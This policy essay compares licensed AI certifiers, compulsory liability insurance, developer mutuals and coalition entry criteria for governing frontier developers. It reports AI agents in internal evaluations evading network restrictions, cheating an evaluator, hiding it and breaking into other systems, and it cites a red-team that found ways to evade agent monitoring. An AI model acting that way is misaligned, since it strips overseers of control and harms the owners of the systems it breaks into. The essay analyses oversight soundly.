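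NEIL's coverage would also be a poor model for AI because, like the factory mutuals' coverage, it mainly pays for damage to members' own property. A mutual for AI developers would have to cover harm to the public, as the Price-Anderson Act does.

When American utilities founded INPO, they had been required to carry insurance for more than twenty years, and a federal agency could close their plants. If frontier developers copied INPO without the insurance requirement or the regulator, a company that disliked its grade could leave and go on selling its models.

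## Licensed private certifiers or compulsory insurance: the choice before lawmakers

Lawmakers could impose some of the requirements that frontier developers do not now face. One proposal would have governments license private bodies to certify developers. Another would require developers to carry liability insurance, which would force insurers to assess them. Both respond to the problem, described in a Fortune opinion piece (2026), that the companies building the most capable models also decide what counts as passing a safety test.

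### How licensed certifiers would work

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to certify AI developers or products. In the basic scheme, the government states the outcome it wants, such as a low risk that a model will help someone make a weapon. Private bodies propose ways to test for that outcome, and the government licenses those with adequate plans. A developer hires a licensed body and receives some legal benefit if it passes the tests. A certifier that does poor work can lose its license.

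Supporters of licensed private certifiers argue that agencies understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They expect competing certifiers to write better rules and keep them current, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that criticizes this approach. The essay credits the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield with the idea of "regulatory markets," in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators.

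Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that opt in would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they wrongfully harm) when customers misuse their models. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that Fathom's version offers a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer took heightened care. A court would assume the developer had taken that care unless the victim produced evidence that it had not.

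Hadfield's version requires developers to take part, so it does not need a legal reward. A voluntary scheme has to give them a reason to join. Protection from lawsuits is valuable to developers because it lets them keep money they would otherwise have to pay to people they harm.

### What the laws and bills say

| Law or bill | Status | Who chooses and pays the certifier | What certification earns |
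|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | The company, if it wants an audit | Evidence that a court can weigh |
| Connecticut's pilot | Starts October 2027 | Not stated, but probably the developer | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Virginia's study | Report due November 2026 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In committee in early September 2026 | The developer, from a licensed list | Compliance with the law, but no shield from lawsuits |

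#### California

SB 813 originally offered much broader protection. Under the March 2025 version, no one involved with a certified AI product could have been sued for injury or property damage unless they had caused the harm intentionally. In its analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the hypothetical example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious faults, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover money from the company or the software's developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards, and noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

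The bill's author agreed to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption, but the final law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, has neither. AI Frontiers describes the bill as having failed, which is true only of the version with a shield. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. Trial lawyers who opposed the 2025 version had argued that courts could already consider such evidence, so certification may add little to a developer's defense.

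Companies do not have to hire an IVO. Those that do can pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing IVOs.

#### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut will approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that ends in March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurable targets, and the state decides whether to approve the applicant. The government therefore has less control over outcomes than it would under the basic model.

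A certified developer can use its certificate as evidence only when a private party, rather than the state, sues over injury or property damage, and only if the certificate addressed that kind of harm. A certificate for safe medical advice would not help in a suit over a car crash. The developer also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required.

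The act does not specify who chooses or pays an IVO, though applicants must explain how they will avoid conflicts of interest. The state can drop an IVO if a model it certified causes the kind of harm the IVO's program was meant to prevent and the failure reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have added IVOs to the state code, but lawmakers reduced it to a study. The final act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires a legislative commission to examine risks, measurements, existing standards and costs. Those topics do not include who should pay the certifiers, which may determine how strict they are.

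#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the only one of the four measures that would require any developers to hire an IVO. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in committee in early September. That month, OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, according to CIO Dive.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply the requirement to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The IVO would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of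 property, and it counts only certain causes, such as a model that helps build a weapon or escapes its developer's control.

The IVO would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A developer could owe $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO or for denying it access. The bill sets no automatic fine for an unfavorable assessment, although regulations could require the developer to correct the problem.

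Trahan's office lists no liability shield for developers in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), but the bill does shield the IVO. After a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only over deaths or serious injuries, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. A careless IVO could lose its license but would not have to compensate anyone.

### The case against letting developers hire their referees

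An essay in AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that judge them. It presents compulsory liability insurance for developers as an alternative, because insurers would put their own capital behind their judgments. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, republished the essay.

The Gujarat pollution audits support the worry about IVOs, and the FRONTIER Act could make the problem worse because so few developers meet its thresholds. If six developers were split evenly among three IVOs, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its income from this work. A ban on tying fees to results would not remove that pressure, because a strict IVO could still lose next year's contract. The bill applies such a ban to a separate annual audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, but it leaves the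 conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to regulators.

The bill does have some protections. The government could order a new assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, although these checks would not be routine, unlike in Gujarat. It would also have to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This exception would give IVOs good reason to put their doubts in writing.

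Lawmakers could go further by having the Commerce Department assign each developer an IVO and collect the fee. The IVO would still have no money at stake, but this would answer most of the essay's objection without requiring insurance, because the IVO would no longer need to please the developer.

### Insurance reaches only as far as liability

An insurer has reason to prevent a harm only if someone could make its customer pay for it. In its comments on a draft California policy report, LawAI acknowledged that compulsory insurance would stop tracking risk if legal gaps, new safe harbors, federal law or weak enforcement meant that developers were not liable for the harm they caused.

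LawAI was especially concerned about people who do not use AI themselves. A developer and its customer can divide their risks by contract, but a bystander has no contract with either. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) therefore recommends letting companies allocate liability among themselves, except for harm to third parties.

A simplified formula shows how liability and the size of the policy affect an insurer's incentives:

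Insurer's expected saving = *d* × *q* × min(*H*, *K*)

Here *d* is the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that victims can make the developer pay, *H* is the harm, and *K* is the policy's limit. The last term is the smaller of *H* and *K*.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $30 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $5 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It is worth buying because it prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, but the insurer may save much less.

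| Chance that victims can collect | Policy limit | Insurer's expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 billion | $50 million |
| 50% | $5 billion | $25 million |
| 100% | $50 million | $500,000 |
| 50% | $50 million | $250,000 |

The insurer could offer a discount large enough to pay for the safeguard only in the first case. A rich developer might still buy the safeguard in the third case, because it would owe the other $4.95 billion itself. For such a company, liability provides most of the incentive, and insurance mainly adds an outsider's judgment. A developer that would go bankrupt before paying the uninsured part has less reason to fear it.

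Existing law may leave large gaps. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have given people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. Ball's proposal would create another gap by shielding developers from liability when customers misuse their models. Using a model to build a weapon is misuse, so the shield could cover one of the disasters that most concern those who wrote the FRONTIER Act.

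Supporters of compulsory insurance can reply that lawmakers should set liability rules at the same time, as Congress did for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act. That is a good answer, but it makes the proposal much harder to pass, because lawmakers would have to agree on who pays when a criminal uses one company's model through another company's product, as well as on how much insurance to require.

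### Could insurers do the job?

Trout and colleagues say insurers are not ready. They believe insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars by 2030, but only if they cooperate on data, standards and models of large losses. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* also favors insurance but concedes that insurers who cannot model a technology's risks cannot effectively reward good behavior.

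Insurers' capacity is a more immediate problem. The largest limits now advertised for AI policies are about $50 million, or 5% of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for property damage. If a law required $1 billion of coverage and no insurer sold it, developers would have to stop work. Some people would welcome that result, but lawmakers should choose it openly instead of leaving the decision to insurers.

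Compulsory insurance could also make a crisis worse. Trout and colleagues note that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, froze construction and grounded aircraft. They estimate that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew. Even developers that had nothing to do with the accident would then have to stop work because they could not buy the required coverage.

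Lawmakers could start by requiring only as much coverage as insurers can supply and raise the requirement each year, with the government covering losses above it. This would keep developers in business, but taxpayers would carry the risk of the largest disasters and would need their own inspector.

Lack of expertise is easier to fix, since insurers can hire the same specialists that an IVO would. Insurers have also spread safeguards before fully understanding a risk. Tech Policy Press credits cyber insurers' anxiety in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) common practice. But that safeguard was simple and already available, and nobody has an equally simple way to stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control.

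### Insurers are hired too

A developer would also choose and pay its insurer. Compulsory insurance would stop it from going uninsured, but not from looking for an insurer that asks fewer questions.

The best reply is that a careless insurer pays claims, while the FRONTIER Act would protect a careless IVO from almost all of them. A large insurer also earns money from insuring cars, houses and factories, so it could afford to lose an AI developer as a customer. A specialist insurer would know more about AI but depend more on each developer.

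This reply is strongest when the insurer keeps a large share of the risk and performs the assessment itself, and weaker when a managing general agent such as AIUC, which pays no claims, makes the decision.

Unlike an insurer, the FRONTIER Act's IVO would also have to examine how a developer uses unreleased models internally, even if nobody could sue over that use, and tell the government about an imminent danger. An insurer might decline to renew the policy without reporting the danger, leaving a rival insurer to take the customer.

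The two proposals therefore work better together. An insurer could choose and pay a licensed IVO, which would give the IVO a client that loses money when an assessment is too lenient. The IVO would still report dangers to the government, including those that no policy covers. People from both camps already work together. Bri Treece of Fathom and Gabriel Weil of LawAI are among Trout's co-authors.

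### Where an insurer's standard would fit

Under the IVO model, AIUC could apply for a license and submit AIUC-1 as its method. In Connecticut, it would have to state acceptable levels of risk and measurable targets, which would help show how reliable a certified agent is. But the pilot covers AI "models," so AIUC might need to show that its tests of agents qualify. California could identify AIUC-1 as an existing standard, and other auditors could then use it.

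AIUC's insurance business could disqualify it from serving as an IVO. California's criteria bar an IVO from accepting payment that depends on the result of its assessment. If AIUC earns a commission only when a company passes and then buys a policy, regulators could reasonably conclude that the commission depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act would also require an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry. That could be difficult for AIUC, whose investors include an Anthropic co-founder.

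Compulsory insurance would give an insurer's standard more power, even if the insurer had no license as a certifier. If every insurer demanded AIUC-1, a developer that did not meet it could not operate legally. Lawmakers would need to specify the minimum coverage, prevent insurers from excluding the main risks, and give developers who were refused coverage a way to appeal.

If certification also shielded developers from lawsuits, it could reverse the incentive that is supposed to keep an insurer's standard strict. Suppose an insurer expects a dangerous developer to cause $40 million in claims a year and can charge a premium of only $15 million. It should refuse the developer or demand changes. But if a certificate blocked three-quarters of the claims, the insurer would expect to pay only $10 million and make $5 million before other costs. The developer's model would be no safer, and victims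 would bear the other $30 million.

An insurer that issued the certificates itself could make an unprofitable customer profitable by passing it, because the certificate would block claims, and it would block more of them the more dangerous the developer was. Even an insurer that hired an independent verification organization (IVO) would want it to be lenient, which would undermine the arrangement that otherwise makes insurers good employers of auditors.

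Lawmakers could avoid this by rewarding certification without reducing victims' rights. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be reward enough. A state could, for instance, buy AI only from certified developers, and if one of them caused harm, its insurer would still have to pay.

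## Could an insurer's certificate decide who joins a coalition of frontier developers?

Frontier developers could form a safety coalition without waiting for lawmakers, and ask applicants for an insurer's certificate instead of a pledge.

### Five tests of an entry criterion

A good entry criterion has to pass five tests:

1. Outsiders can check whether a company meets it.
2. Careless companies find it harder to meet than careful ones.
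3. Members cannot rewrite it whenever they like.
4. It covers the dangers that the coalition exists to prevent.
5. A company that stays out loses enough to make it reconsider.

Suppose membership, with its shared research and access to customers, is worth $100 million a year to any developer. A careful developer already has most of the required safeguards and would spend $20 million to meet the criterion. A careless one would have to spend $300 million. The careful developer joins and the careless one stays out. In general, a criterion separates the two when:

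cost to a careful developer < value of membership < cost to a careless developer

A pledge that costs either of them $1 million in legal fees separates nobody, because both would sign.

The coalition may still want the careless developer as a member if it becomes careful first. If membership were worth $400 million, the developer would gain by spending $300 million on safeguards, but it would gain more by spending $50 million to deceive the auditor. A coalition that offers its members more therefore needs a criterion that is harder to cheat.

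### How developers' own pledges have held up

The White House obtained eight commitments from AI companies in 2023 and 2024, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the publications of 16 companies, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that each had kept its commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

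A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might protect its weights well and have good reason to keep the details secret, and some of the 16 build few models of their own, so the scores are a poor guide to how safe each company was. But they show that outsiders could not tell who had kept the commitments. The White House had set up no way to monitor compliance.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Membership may have raised their scores, but all six had also signed in the first round, so they may have been keener or published more from the start.

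At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. By late 2025, eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The companies that did publish frameworks have often changed them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 12 revisions by seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers gave a public account of eight of the revisions. Someone who read only those accounts could not have fully identified 64% of the changes and would have found no hint of 30%. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly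 by a doubling of the pace of research from 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates," although DeepMind's announcement said it had sharpened such definitions.

These figures show how easily pledges change, but they don't show that the developers became less safe. Zhu also counted 173 new commitments in the frameworks. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the classification and all of the cross-checks, and no second person classified the changes independently. Still, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already found that some developers loosened commitments without clearly explaining why.

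#### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known change on February 24, 2026, when it issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed a commitment to pause. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

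Anthropic's stated reasons for narrowing its safety policy pledge concerned its competitors. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead." According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

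This reasoning makes sense for a company acting alone, and it also supports a coalition. A developer that pauses by itself may lose customers to its rivals, but it loses far fewer if those rivals have to meet the same conditions. Members' own policies would make a bad entry criterion, though. Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise without needing anyone's permission. It then revised the policy four more times by July 8, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

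*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several ways of governing AI and rates developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest design in its sample. This is partly because when one developer relaxes its standards, the others have a commercial incentive to follow.

### The White House accord

The closest thing to a coalition of frontier developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to assess those controls, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some of the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

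The accord is less than 400 words long. Trump called it "morally binding," but it includes no way to hold a company liable for a breach, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). One of the signers, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the first draft. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the text before the meeting.

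The original accord had no deadlines. In December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but no date applies to the auditors' findings.

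The dates make it easy to see on January 1 which companies have hired an auditor, but a careless developer can hire one about as easily as a careful developer can. The auditors may also start work a month before the companies have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. Because each company sets its own internal standards, six auditors could apply six different sets of rules.

The accord does better on subject matter. It covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI systems that unintentionally hack other systems. These risks are closer to catastrophe than most of what insurers now cover.

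It has been less successful at drawing in holdouts. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed, and neither has lost any obvious benefit by refusing. A refusal is also weak evidence about a company's safety. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that two weeks before the lunch, Microsoft published a draft code under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Elon Musk, who did sign, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework."

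### AIUC-1 as an entry criterion

AIUC-1 would improve on these pledges in some ways, because outsiders check each vendor and no vendor can change the requirements alone. Careless vendors probably find it harder to pass than careful ones, but no published pass rate confirms this. AIUC can still revise the standard every quarter, and AIUC earns more when more companies pass.

The standard is too narrow to decide who joins, because it certifies deployed agents and not the companies that supply the underlying models. The most alarming incidents of 2026 happened inside those companies. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed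 some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An AIUC-1 auditor examining a customer-service agent that ran on an OpenAI model would have had no reason to look for any of this.

To screen frontier developers, AIUC would need a different standard that covers how a developer contains models during tests, how it protects their weights, who can stop a training run, and whether anyone has ever tested that power. Dattani believes AIUC's method would work on developers too, but a certificate for agents is not evidence that it would.

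#### What could persuade a company the size of Anthropic?

Even a perfect standard would not attract developers unless they gained something by meeting it, and insurance alone offers them very little. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. The largest coverage limit that insurers advertise for AI policies is about $50 million, or 0.3% of that revenue.

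The table compares three possible rewards for a developer that earns $17 billion every quarter, or $68 billion a year. The premiums, discounts and share of customers are invented.

| Reward for meeting the criterion | Assumption | Value per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount on a $50 million policy | 25% off a $5 million premium | $1.25 million | 0.002% |
| Discount on a $10 billion policy | 25% off a $200 million premium | $50 million | 0.07% |
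| Customers who insist on the certificate | 5% of sales | $3.4 billion | 5% |

Suppose that meeting the criterion delays a new model and costs the developer $1 billion in sales. Neither discount would come close to making up for that, even if insurers could offer a policy 200 times larger than today's. Sales to customers who demand a certificate could, so the certificate would influence a frontier developer mainly through those buyers, such as governments, banks and hospitals.

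Buyers' threat to drop uncertified developers has to be believable. A bank that relies on a developer's model might keep buying it even if the developer had no certificate, especially if no rival's model is as good. Buyers would have more influence if several certified developers sold similar models, because a buyer could switch without giving up much.

### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout and colleagues sketch a nonprofit mutual in which frontier developers would insure one another against catastrophes. The members would coordinate on good practice and jointly fund safety research, which each has reason to leave to the others. Ordinary insurers and reinsurers would contribute expertise and some money, but Trout and colleagues do not expect them to provide most of the funding.

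Shared losses would give members a reason to inspect one another. Suppose six developers divide every loss equally, and one of them could spend $300 million on a safeguard that reduces expected losses by $600 million. Its own share of that saving is only $100 million, so it would skip the safeguard. The other five would save $500 million between them, so they would have good reason to require it. Musk's complaint about homework would still apply, but each developer would help pay for the others' mistakes.

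Existing members would also have reason to reject a dangerous applicant. If the applicant added a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, it would raise expected losses by $100 million a year. If it paid a premium of $40 million a year, admitting it would cost the existing members an expected $60 million a year.

That caution would protect the mutual's money without necessarily making the public safer. A rejected developer could go on building the same models, and the mutual would not have to pay for the harm. A coalition needs such a developer to join and follow its rules. A mutual could offer provisional membership, with frequent inspections and little coverage until the developer had fixed its worst problems. Trout and colleagues describe another possibility, a law that makes the rest of the industry pay the part of a catastrophe's cost that would bankrupt the responsible developer.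 Members would then pay for an outsider's disaster too, so they would want the outsider to join.

The mutual's members could together rewrite its rules, though no single member could. The mutual could guard against this by giving reinsurers or public representatives a veto over any change that weakens a rule.

The mutual would also need a lot of capital. If each of six members contributed $5 billion, it could pay $30 billion, but Trout and colleagues consider disasters with direct losses in the hundreds of billions. They discuss raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds are expensive because the issuer has to set aside the full amount in advance, and they supply only about 0.5% of cyber coverage. Investors would also need someone to assess the developers first, so the bonds could not replace audits.

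Trout and colleagues propose that the government cover losses above what the industry could pay, and demand security and transparency in return. The government could also share summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. No private evaluator could produce those scores, and they would help the mutual's admission decisions better reflect the most serious dangers.

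For now this mutual is only a proposal, and developers could easily refuse to join a voluntary version. NEIL, the mutual that insures American nuclear plants, has influence over their owners because federal rules require them to carry coverage that nobody else sells.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Developers can also open themselves to outside evaluation without buying insurance. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safeguards. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto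 the reports. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organizations in November.

This kind of access can uncover problems that an audit of a finished product would miss. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring and discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

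Independent evaluators have little power. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that they can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They argue that real control requires a named person who can halt a system, and evidence that someone has used or tested that authority. Evaluators also do not issue a pass or fail that a coalition could use, and they first gained access through promises from the companies they examine.

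A coalition could fix some of this by contract. Members could agree that evaluators report to the coalition as well as to the developer, and that a developer loses its membership if it withdraws the evaluators' access or ignores an urgent warning. The evaluators would still not pay for a disaster they failed to foresee, but a developer could no longer quietly end the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

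| Possible criterion | Can outsiders check it? | Harder for careless companies? | Can members rewrite it? | Covers catastrophes? | Costly to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own pledge | Rarely | No | Yes | On paper | No |
| White House accord | Only the hiring of an auditor | Barely | Each sets its own standards | Partly | No |
| AIUC-1 | Partly | Probably | No, but AIUC can | No | Not for a frontier developer |
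| Developers' mutual | If it publishes its findings | Yes, if it inspects | Only together | Up to what members would owe | Only if coverage is compulsory |
| Embedded evaluators | Through their reports | No pass mark yet | Each controls its evaluators' access | Yes | No |

### AIUC's case for combining insurance, standards and audits

AIUC's founders argue in *Underwriting Superintelligence* that insurance, standards and audits reinforce one another. Audits against a standard help an insurer set its prices, and the claims it pays show where the standard and the audits need to improve.

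If this argument is right, a coalition could set a stronger criterion than any in the table by requiring developers to buy coverage from a mutual that chose and paid the embedded evaluators. The evaluators would give the mutual the inside knowledge that an insurer normally lacks. If they warned of a problem, the mutual could raise the developer's premium, demand a safeguard or cancel its coverage. Cancellation would end the developer's membership in the coalition. Hartford's boiler inspectors had similar support, because their employer could cancel the policy of an owner who ignored them.

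But the process depends on claims, and frontier developers would produce few relevant ones. Car insurers learn from thousands of crashes, while the few frontier developers might go ten years without a catastrophe and then have one that kills everyone. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn first from ordinary AI agents and apply the same tools to developers later. Some of that knowledge should carry over, such as how to investigate an incident and word a policy. But a thousand claims over mistaken refunds would be much less useful for judging whether a model might escape its developer's control.

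The mutual would have to learn from near misses instead. After OpenAI disclosed its incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' live systems. The mutual could require every member to run such a search each quarter and share the results, which would give it evidence long before anyone made a claim.

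### Extinction, rich developers and foreign rivals

The most serious objection is that nobody can insure against human extinction, because no one would be left to make a claim or pay it. Even in disasters far short of extinction, a mutual that can pay only $30 billion would lose no more from $10 trillion in damage than from $30 billion.

One reply is that insurers could help prevent the smaller accidents that might come first. Gabriel Weil, one of Trout's co-authors, would expand punitive damages to cover what a near miss could have cost. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and does $100 million of damage before engineers stop it. If the escape had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, a court could add $10 billion in punitive damages. The developer and its insurer would then have good reason to prevent even a minor escape.

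The reply only partly succeeds. A jury would struggle to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the lower figure would reduce the extra damages to $100 million. Trout and colleagues note that scholars disagree about punitive damages, since limiting them would make liability easier to insure. And a system that hides its intentions well might cause no near misses. For dangers of that kind, a coalition should give evaluators the authority to stop a model, however the insurer prices the risk.

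Rich developers raise a different problem because they can bear many losses themselves. A company with billions in revenue does not need a $50 million policy, but it may have already committed much of that revenue. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A developer with commitments on that scale might struggle to pay a $20 billion judgment. A coalition could let each member pay the first $1 billion of any loss and require coverage above that. Members would then bear the small losses they could afford, and an outside insurer would still have to decide whether each developer was safe enough to insure.

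The coalition would have less influence over developers abroad, which need no American coverage to build a model. Amodei has said that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. American buyers or a law could require the certificate from anyone selling in the United States, so foreign developers that wanted those customers would have to comply. That requirement would not affect a developer that sold only at home or gave its models away.

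Governments would have to deal with the rest. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites, so rivals can sometimes check one another. The United States and China have so far agreed only on a channel for handling AI incidents. Meanwhile, a domestic coalition would reduce the danger from its own members, unless its rules slowed them so much that less careful developers abroad took the lead.

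### When refusing an outsider breaks the law

American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors not to deal with another company, and a coalition's entry criterion could become such an agreement. The Supreme Court considered a dispute over a safety standard in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A manufacturer alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests a gas industry association used to deny its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner. The court allowed the suit to proceed.

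*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the national boiler code, which insurers' engineers had helped write. A manufacturer with a representative on one of the code's committees helped obtain an official letter that cast doubt on a rival's safety device, and its sales staff used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device. The committee's chairman, who prepared the letter, worked for the insurer Hartford. The court held the engineering society liable, although it had not set out to harm anyone.

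Antitrust law therefore discourages some of the strongest ways to attract holdouts. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers need, signed the White House accord. If the signers agreed that Nvidia would sell chips only to developers with a certificate, almost every developer would want one. But the same agreement would let Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI cut off a competitor by writing a standard the competitor could not meet.

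Letting an insurer decide who joins would reduce the coalition's antitrust risk but not eliminate it. An insurer that independently turns down a dangerous customer has made no agreement with the customer's rivals. But if the developers own the insurer, or agree among themselves to shun anyone it rejects, a court could treat the exclusion as an agreement among the developers. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts.

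The coalition could lower the legal risk by publishing its criterion, admitting any company that meets it, and having people with no stake in an applicant's rivals judge applications and hear appeals. It could also reserve some jointly funded research for members, which is easier to defend than cutting outsiders off from chips. Customers can go further, because a bank or government agency that decides on its own to buy only certified models is not conspiring with an uncertified developer's competitors. If the coalition needed a stronger threat than the loss of those customers, Congress could grant an antitrust exemption and have a public agency approve the criterion and any later change to it.
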